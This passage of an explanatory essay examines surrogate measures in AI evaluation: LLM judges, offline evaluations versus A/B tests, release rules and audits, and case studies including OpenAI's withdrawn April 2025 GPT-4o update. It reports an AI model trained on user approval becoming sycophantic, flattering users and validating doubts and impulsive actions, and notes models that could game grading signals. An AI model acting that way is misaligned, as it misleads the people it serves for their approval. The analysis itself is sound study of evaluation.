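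If a new model is right at least as often as the judge, using the judge makes each human label worth at most two. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 150 right ones. The judge is correct 85% of the time, but 150 of its 250 rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is 1/3, so 1,000 human labels used with the judge are worth 1,500 without it.

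Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that an LLM judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed a factor of two for frontier models. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. For instance, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it judges, the number of labels needed could fall by up to a factor of eight.

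This seems to conflict with Landesberg and Narayan, who report a 14-fold reduction in cost. But they reuse one curve for five policies and leave the cost of the audits out of that figure. Dorner and colleagues assume that the developer must estimate the judge's bias again for each model, because that bias can vary greatly between models. Suppose the judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. A model that gets those 80 questions and 5 others right will disagree with the key only on those 5, so it scores 95. A better model that gets the 80 and 15 others right will score only 85 and rank below the worse model. A large saving depends on the judge's errors being similar across policies, and a small audit can confirm this only roughly.

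### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

A judge that ranks policies well may still be poor at picking the best answer to a given prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its grades correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-graded answer achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

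The overall correlation is higher because some prompts lead to worse answers from every policy. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in grades and 81% of the variation in labels, but they don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Easy comparisons can inflate the overall correlation further. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, it rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling ordinary answers apart.

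Ties were also a problem, because the judge used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two answers was better, its choices captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. However, some of those pairs were easy, and pairwise judging did worse than separate grades in a stricter test with four answers per prompt.

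Calibration can't solve this problem, because a calibration curve that never slopes downwards cannot rank a lower-graded answer above a higher-graded one. In tests with five other judges, calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the chosen answers. The choice of judge mattered much more. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B achieved only 19%. Landesberg acknowledges that the reference labels are also proxies for quality, so these percentages could differ with human ratings.

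### Systems that adapt to the judge

Even a carefully validated LLM judge can become unreliable as the systems it grades change. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz) describes how this happens in search engines and in chatbots that look up documents before answering. Developers increasingly build LLM judges into these products to rank documents or filter training data, and human assessors confirm that this often improves the results. But if a similar judge then evaluates the product, part of the high score comes from the product already using that judge's preferences. Earlier studies that found good agreement between judges and people mostly used systems without a built-in judge, so their findings may not apply to newer ones.

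Dietz argues from earlier studies and reports no new measurements of how fast agreement declines. The argument is plausible, since a product tuned to a judge belongs to a different intervention class from the products used to validate the judge. How the product uses the judge probably matters too. A calibrated curve could still work if the product only uses the judge for best-of-N sampling, which meets Prentice's fourth condition for a given prompt, but the curve may fail if developers train the product on the judge's grades. Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgements on current systems in every round of evaluation, because developers cannot build human assessors into a product as they can a judge.

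### Language models in place of participants

Some companies use a language model's predictions (S) in place of users' actual behaviour (T) in A/B tests. Persson and colleagues show that calibrated predictions recover the average effect on people under the surrogacy and comparability assumptions above. The predictions must reflect everything about the treatment that affects human behaviour, but they don't have to match that behaviour exactly.

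Persson and colleagues tested this on headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, Upworthy had compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. GPT-4o mini predicted the share of readers who would click on each headline, and they averaged ten predictions per headline.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on clicks, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
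|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but were much too small. The last two methods, which can fit curved relationships, still give estimates about a third too small. Because this remaining difference is within sampling error, Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap. That conclusion is too strong, since the data are also compatible with a gap twice as large as the one they found.

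Random variation in the model's answers is one reason for the shortfall. In a linear calibration, this noise multiplies the estimated effect by V/(V + σ²/K), where V is the variance of the real differences between predictions, σ² is the variance of the noise in one answer and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, using one answer per headline halves the estimated effect, while averaging ten preserves 91% of it. Averaging more answers can't correct systematic errors in the model's predictions about readers.

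Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* acknowledges that headlines are also close to an ideal case. The treatments are short texts of a familiar kind, and thousands of past tests are available for calibration. A new layout or pricing scheme has few precedents, so the company would have little evidence for the calibration in the cases where it would most like to avoid a human test. The calibration may also stop working when the provider updates the model. Spotify therefore suggests using predictions to discard weak ideas before a human test, or to make the test's estimates more precise.

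Long-term outcomes are even harder to predict. To know whether a change will help it keep subscribers, a company would need the model's predictions to be a valid surrogate for clicks, and clicks to be a valid surrogate for staying subscribed.

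## Replacing A/B tests with offline evaluations

A judge that grades answers well may still be a poor guide to which product changes a company should release. Companies usually decide with an A/B test, the software equivalent of a randomised trial. Because users get the changed version at random, a difference in outcomes larger than sampling error is an effect of the change.

A/B tests need many users and take time. If 60% of customers resolve their problem with an automated support agent, a company needs about 53,000 customers on each version to measure a change in that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and many changes have effects no larger than that. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant at Meta for which each result takes seven days and a typical experiment covers only a handful of the versions that teams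 want to compare. At Spotify, only about 12% of A/B tests end with a successful change going out to users, according to the company's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. An offline evaluation, in which a judge grades both versions on stored tasks, takes much less time and needs no live users, so teams may want to skip the A/B test whenever the grades rise.

### Four claims about an evaluation

Schultzberg asks when skipping the A/B test is safe. The intervention (Z) is one change to a product, the effect on S is the change in the average grade, and the effect on T is the change in what users do. He separates four claims people may be making when they call an evaluation valid.

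| Claim | What researchers compare | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level validity | Single outputs | The judge's grades agree with people's |
| Cross-system validity | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level surrogacy | Users within one A/B test | Prentice's fourth condition |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Product changes | Effects on S predict effects on T |

Developers usually check output-level or cross-system validity, but the decision to release a change without an A/B test depends on trial-level surrogacy, which is how well the change's effect on the offline score predicts its effect on user outcomes. Unit-level surrogacy is hard to check here because the grades belong to stored tasks and the outcomes to live users, so no single unit has both a surrogate measurement and a true outcome.

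His proof that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent rests on two artificial products. In the first, a user's T depends only on S and random noise, so Prentice's fourth condition holds in every A/B test, but the slope of the relation differs from one change to the next. Four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on S | Change in T per point of S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
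| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

Half the changes that raise S by one point lower T, and so do half of those that raise S by two points. The size of the gain in S therefore doesn't help predict whether a change will lower T.

In the second product, each change raises the average S and the average T by the same amount, so the effects match perfectly across changes. But individual users' S and T vary independently around those averages. Among users with the same S, those on the new version still have a higher T on average, so the fourth condition fails in every test.

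### Recovering the relationship from past changes

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, a company needs a log of changes that it both evaluated offline and A/B tested. It can then apply the meta-analytic method, treating each change as one trial. Noise is a serious problem because most product changes have small effects.

Schultzberg's running example is a support agent with 200 past changes. The true effects on S have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and sampling error adds 1, so 4/5 or 0.8 of the observed variance is real. The true effects on T have a variance of only 0.09, and sampling error adds another 0.09, so half the observed variance is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe about:

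0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might discard a useful evaluation. The correction is to subtract the noise, which the company can calculate from the standard errors of its own tests. In this example the squared covariance of the effects is 0.216, and independent errors don't change it on average:

before correction: R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

after correction: R² = 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

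The corrected estimate is much closer to the true R² on average, but it is imprecise and tends to be somewhat too high when the data are noisy. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both effects, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13. The corrected estimate averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17.

The subtraction also requires the errors in S and T to be independent. If a company grades the same conversations that supply its user outcomes, a lucky sample can raise both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5 in the simulations, the corrected R² averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.60.

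Many real logs have another defect, because companies often A/B test only the changes that did well offline. This narrows the range of S, and the subtraction may then remove more variance than the log contains. Schultzberg gives a case where the estimate is 1 although the true value is 0.6. He also provides a correction, but to use it, the company has to know what rule it used to screen past changes.

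### A rule for releasing, testing or dropping a change

Once the company has these estimates, it can predict the effect of a new change from its offline gain x. In the example, past changes raised S by 0.5 points and T by 0.05 points on average, and the covariance of the effects (0.465) divided by the observed variance of S (5) gives a slope of 0.093:

expected effect on T = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

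The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. If the company accepts a 10% risk that a released change has no effect or does harm, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Solving for x gives 2.94 percentage points, which is the surrogate threshold effect calculated with a 10% risk instead of a 95% prediction interval. If S falls by more than 3.02 percentage points, the chance that the change would help is below 10%, and the company drops it. The company runs A/B tests on changes that fall between these two thresholds.

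| True R² | Gain in S needed for release | Released | Dropped | Still A/B tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.6, which would be respectable in medicine, four changes in five would still need an A/B test. Halving the evaluation's standard error would help somewhat, by lowering the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

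The table also assumes that the company knows the true variances and averages. When Schultzberg estimated them from simulated logs of 100 changes each, with a target risk of 5%, one log in five produced a rule whose risk exceeded the target. With 400 changes, 6% of logs did, but few teams will have 400 comparable A/B tests.

### A judge that is less accurate on one version

Adding tasks reduces sampling error but not bias in the judge. Suppose 63% of the old version's answers are good and 65% of the new version's are, a true gain of 2 points. The judge approves 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If these rates are the same for both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points. This underestimate does little harm, because the same error shrinks the measured gain from every other change by the same proportion.

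Now suppose the judge approves only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because they are in a style that it tends to mark down. The approval rates are then:

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Language models are known to favour their own outputs, so replacing the model inside a product could easily cause this kind of error, whereas a small prompt edit might not.

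People can label answers from both versions to measure how much the judge's accuracy differs between them, but this is expensive. Measuring a gap between 90% and 87% accuracy on good answers with a standard error of one point takes about 2,000 good answers from each version. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy on good answers and on bad answers each differs by at most three points between versions, then a reported loss of 0.25 points means the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

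### The test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg applied the whole procedure to 183 A/B tests from Upworthy, the news site whose headlines Persson and colleagues also used. Each test contributed one comparison between two headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it described what readers would get. T was the share of readers who clicked.

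The R² was just 0.023, even after correcting for noise. Noise was not the main problem this time, since about 93% of the variance in the effects on S and 74% of the variance in the effects on T was real, so an uncorrected R² would be only about a third too low. At a 10% risk, the threshold for release was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so under the rule every change had to go to an A/B test. Splitting the headlines into ten classes of 9 to 27 comparisons each did not help. The highest R² was 0.15, and none of the relationships was distinguishable from zero.

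The judge scored clarity, but the outcome was clicks, and a headline that hides the point of a story may well attract more clicks. The result is therefore weak evidence against LLM judges in general, since an evaluation designed to predict clicks might have done better. The useful finding is that the rule releases nothing when the evidence for the surrogate is poor, whereas a team that looked only for higher grades would have released many of these headlines.

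### Pooling unlike changes

A company with few past changes of each kind will be tempted to combine them, and this can create a relationship that doesn't exist within any kind. Suppose prompt edits lower both S and T by 3 points on average, while model replacements raise both by 3. Within each class the effects on S and T have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. In the combined log, the difference between the two classes adds 9 to each variance and to the covariance:

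R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The evaluation has only detected whether a change was a prompt edit or a model replacement, which the company already knew, and it can't distinguish a good prompt edit from a bad one. In a less extreme simulation, R² was 0.72 for one class, 0.02 for another, and 0.27 for the two combined. When Schultzberg applied the combined rule to the weaker class with a target risk of 5%, 10.6% of the released changes were harmful. A company should therefore define its intervention classes before it looks at the data. It makes an extreme version of the same mistake if it validates a benchmark on models of very different ability and then uses it to judge small product changes.

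The relationship can reverse between classes, as it did at Meta. Li and colleagues used a classifier that estimates the chance of a user returning within six hours, and compared its scores with engagement in A/B tests. In one batch of five tests, 22 comparisons were between models from different capability tiers. All 22 showed a clear effect on engagement, but the raw score had the wrong sign in each. Li and colleagues had used earlier tests to fit a formula that also accounted for the tiers, and it gave the correct sign for all 22.

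They then checked the formula, unchanged, on 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. The raw score predicted the wrong direction 31 times and the formula never did, but almost all of the improvement came from comparisons across tiers. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, where the two versions had similar ability, the formula was hardly better than the raw score. The A/B tests confirmed 25 of the 42 effects the formula predicted and 23 of the 40 the raw score predicted.

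### Audit experiments

Even if the rule is well estimated, once the company releases changes with large offline gains without testing them, it stops learning whether such gains help users. In the running example, the company still runs A/B tests only on changes with an effect on S between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If larger gains stop helping users, the results of these tests may not change.

The relationship is likely to change. Developers may learn to raise the grade without improving the product, as in reward hacking. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users also change their prompts when the model changes, which a fixed set of tasks cannot capture. For example, an old model might succeed on 90% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, and a new model on 92% and 50%. If a fifth of the stored tasks are hard, the success rate rises from 78% to 84%. But if users of the new model start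 to bring it hard problems half the time, its success rate in the A/B test is only 71%, lower than the old model's even though the new model is better on both kinds of prompt. The company would then also have to reconsider whether the success rate is the right T.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, gains in S beyond 2 points reduce the benefit to users. The company still releases about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now do harm, three times the promised limit. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

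The remedy is to audit the rule by A/B testing a random sample of the changes that qualify for release under it. The sample must be random because the changes that worried someone would not represent the rest. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The company can audit a change without delaying its release by giving it to most users at once and withholding it from a small comparison group. However, auditing 40% of releases gives up much of the reduction in A/B tests, and the best rate is still unknown.

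### Nubank's customer support agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published comparisons of offline and online effects across versions of a real AI product. The product is an agent that answers questions about card deliveries for Nubank, a digital bank. LLM judges checked its conversations for five kinds of failure. Online, the bank asked customers whether they would recommend the service and measured satisfaction as the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors.

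Across ten new versions, those with fewer failures offline generally had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by up to 37 points, while a version that improved little offline barely changed satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that versions that improve offline will also improve online.

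The data support a narrower conclusion. The plot has no correlation coefficient or correction for noise. The baseline agent could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person, whereas later versions could track a card and send a new one. Much of the correlation may reflect these added abilities, so it might not hold for small prompt edits. The bank also used the judges' scores to exclude unpromising versions before any customer saw them. The log therefore lacks versions that scored badly but might have pleased customers, which would be the most informative cases.

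A follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), replaced customers with simulated ones. Across four versions of the agent, failure rates in simulated and real conversations had a correlation of 0.74, although two versions swapped places in the ranking. With only four data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. Judges graded both sets of conversations, so even a perfect correlation would show only that grades on simulated conversations predict grades on real ones, not that the grades predict customer satisfaction.

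The bank's use of simulation is easier to defend than the correlation. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of a later agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then A/B tested the one they chose. That configuration raised the share of customers who finished without human help by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. A surrogate can be less reliable when it screens candidates than when it replaces the A/B test, because the test will normally catch a bad choice before full release. The remaining risk is that the bank discards a good candidate without knowing it. Spotify similarly wrote in December 2026 that AI looks more promising for making experiments efficient than for replacing them.

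### Twenty tests of GitHub Copilot

Results from a coding assistant were less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett et al., 2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests across two phases of development. No association remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some associations changed sign between phases, but this could be chance, since each phase had at most ten tests.

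Models that scored higher on one benchmark, which replays editing sessions, tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, with rank correlations for dismissals of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases. The score can mislead because it may partly reflect how often a model makes suggestions. The benchmarks also can't detect changes outside the model. When the developers stopped the editor from showing suggestions that a user had already ignored, dismissals fell by 22% with the same model.

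### Netflix's check of the surrogate index

Netflix tried to shorten A/B tests rather than replace them. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 past tests of personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions. They predicted each user's average outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, then compared the resulting decisions with those based on the full 63 days.

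The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, so a method that never found one would have agreed that often. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% also had a clear benefit at 63 days, and none had a clear harm. But the index found only 65% of the versions with a clear benefit, so Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements. Two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many, and Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the faster cycle is probably worthwhile.

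Predicting a 63-day average from its first 14 days is easier than predicting users' behaviour from a judge's grades. S and T are the same measure in the same people, and the first 14 days are part of the average, so some agreement is automatic. The conditions are also favourable because all the tests concerned one class of change. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners expect early readings of an outcome to predict it less well for new products, radical changes and infrequent events such as travel bookings.

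## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

An A/B test shows how a change affects whatever the company measures, and that measure may be a surrogate. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

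### What changed in training

OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. The company trains updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

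A small shift in weights could do this. Suppose, as an invented example, that flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 3 points and raises its thumbs reward by 5. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs reward 0.3, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.6 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.2 points, so training will encourage it.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, so the cause is an inference. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a newspaper investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, concludes more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

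### The evidence before release

OpenAI describes the results of its checks but gives no figures for them.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
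| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI wrote that the experts who did hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy.

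These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

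The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates both had this problem. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so even a test that measured sycophancy would have missed any that was already in the March version.

### Approval as a surrogate

The intervention (Z) was replacing the March version of GPT-4o with the new one. The surrogate (S) was short-term approval, as shown by ratings, preferences and return visits. The true outcome (T) was users' longer-term interest, such as whether the chatbot helped them make sound decisions. On April 29, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

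Suppose users ask about business plans, half of which are good. The old version assesses every plan correctly, and 80% of users with good plans approve of its answer, but only 40% of those with bad plans do. The new version praises every plan, so approval stays at 80% for good plans but rises to 70% for bad ones. Average approval rises from 60% to 75%, while correct assessments fall from 100% to 50%. All of the old version's approved answers are correct, but only 53% of the new version's are, so Prentice's fourth condition fails. This is a surrogate paradox because approval rises and correctness falls even though users of the new version still approve of correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

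The A/B test also could not independently check the new reward signal, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. A model trained to earn approval should get more of it in a test, whether it has learned to help people or to flatter them.

As in ACCORD, the suspected harm came about in a way that the measure guiding the decision did not capture. The fluoride case is an even closer parallel, because the flattery that raises approval can itself make the advice worse.

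It is not certain that T fell. OpenAI withdrew the update after monitoring early usage and feedback, but published no measurement of harm to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these occurred over a longer period in which ChatGPT also ran on other versions, so they don't establish what the April update did.

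### What the criteria would have required

OpenAI could have tested Prentice's fourth condition before release by taking answers that users had liked from each version and asking raters to judge how honest and useful they were, without telling the raters which version wrote them. Neither account mentions such a comparison.

Ratings of single answers would still be a surrogate for longer-term outcomes, which can be measured but take more time. In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This result was a reason to doubt that daily return visits indicate benefit, although the explanation may be that unhappy people use chatbots more.

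The causal pathway approach would have been the most useful of the three. Anyone applying it would have asked how a model could earn more approval without giving more help, and flattery is an obvious answer. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's guidelines discouraged flattery. OpenAI could have run a sycophancy test on both versions without involving any users. Unlike the doctors in ACCORD, OpenAI knew about the harmful path in advance, but its release decision did not include any measure of that path.

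A meta-analysis was much less realistic. OpenAI counted only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. With five data points, even a correlation of 0.9 between effects on S and T would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. OpenAI also tests many smaller adjustments, which could supply more data, but it would have needed to measure T for each. A relationship found in earlier updates might also not have held for this one, because adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the reward arguably made it a new class of intervention.

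### Experiments on sycophantic answers

Several experiments have since measured how sycophantic answers affect people's approval and judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an answer that endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to endorse or disapprove of what they had done. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

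| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A company that measured only the outcomes in the first two rows would have chosen the endorsing chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

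The evidence that people were worse off is strongest for the imagined disputes, because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so the disapproving answers may account for part of each difference. But the endorsing chatbot in the third experiment was fairly realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

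*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in political conversations with 3,285 people. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their views and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased, but their own opinions became more extreme and more confident. Validation made the chatbots more enjoyable, but the change in opinions came from one-sided facts. A chatbot might therefore keep much of its appeal while giving people both sides of an argument.

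Approval can also fail because users don't notice the problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with help from a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic one misled them, but most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both highly. Users detect sycophancy better when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' answers to questions about uncritical agreement and excessive deference separated the more sycophantic chatbots from the others by 2.3 standard deviations. A release test could include such questions alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although they may not help with problems too hard for users to recognise a mistake.

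Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They first tested how often each version gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.52 points lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

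Those results come from different tasks, so they don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have had a colder tone. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails showed no detectable difference in quality. Sycophancy may do little damage on easy tasks.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence against the more alarming conclusions. In the experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, then chose either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer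 together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would move the two groups' choices further apart.

A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, made participants' choices converge less than the ordinary one did, but left them no further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and allow for it. They also point out that in the study by Rathje and colleagues, only models with special instructions changed political attitudes, while standard models had no effect.

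These findings are compatible if approval rises as a critical chatbot becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls once the chatbot is more sycophantic than ordinary models. Training on approval would then make a frank model more flattering, but only up to a point. This does not explain why users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the April version, though they may have liked other changes in the update.

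### Release decisions and newer models

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it had said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to the true endpoint, T, than a thumbs-up is, but people can remain satisfied with advice that harms them.

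When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model in offline evaluations. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because it comes from real conversations, but a sycophancy grade is another surrogate, and OpenAI now trains against it. A model might learn to avoid open flattery while still accepting users' mistaken assumptions. Naveed and Fain found that one of these behaviours can change without the other. Their mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of answers, but the mild version accepted users' assumptions in 59% of answers and the strong version in 72%.

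User approval still influences what OpenAI releases. After some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the company made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

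Newer models are still sycophantic, but apparently not increasingly so. Naveed and Fain found that the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still test for it internally. The card does report results for emotional reliance and self-harm in long simulated conversations. On self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on real users. It released the model while continuing to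 investigate why the two results disagreed.

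## Benchmark scores and what people achieve with the model

Unlike OpenAI's A/B test, a benchmark involves no users, but developers often cite high scores as a sign that a new model will be more useful. Here the intervention (Z) is replacing one model with another, the surrogate (S) is the benchmark score, and the true outcome (T) is what people achieve with the model. In medicine and software, researchers have studied both the models' scores and people using the models.

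### A trial of chatbots for medical advice

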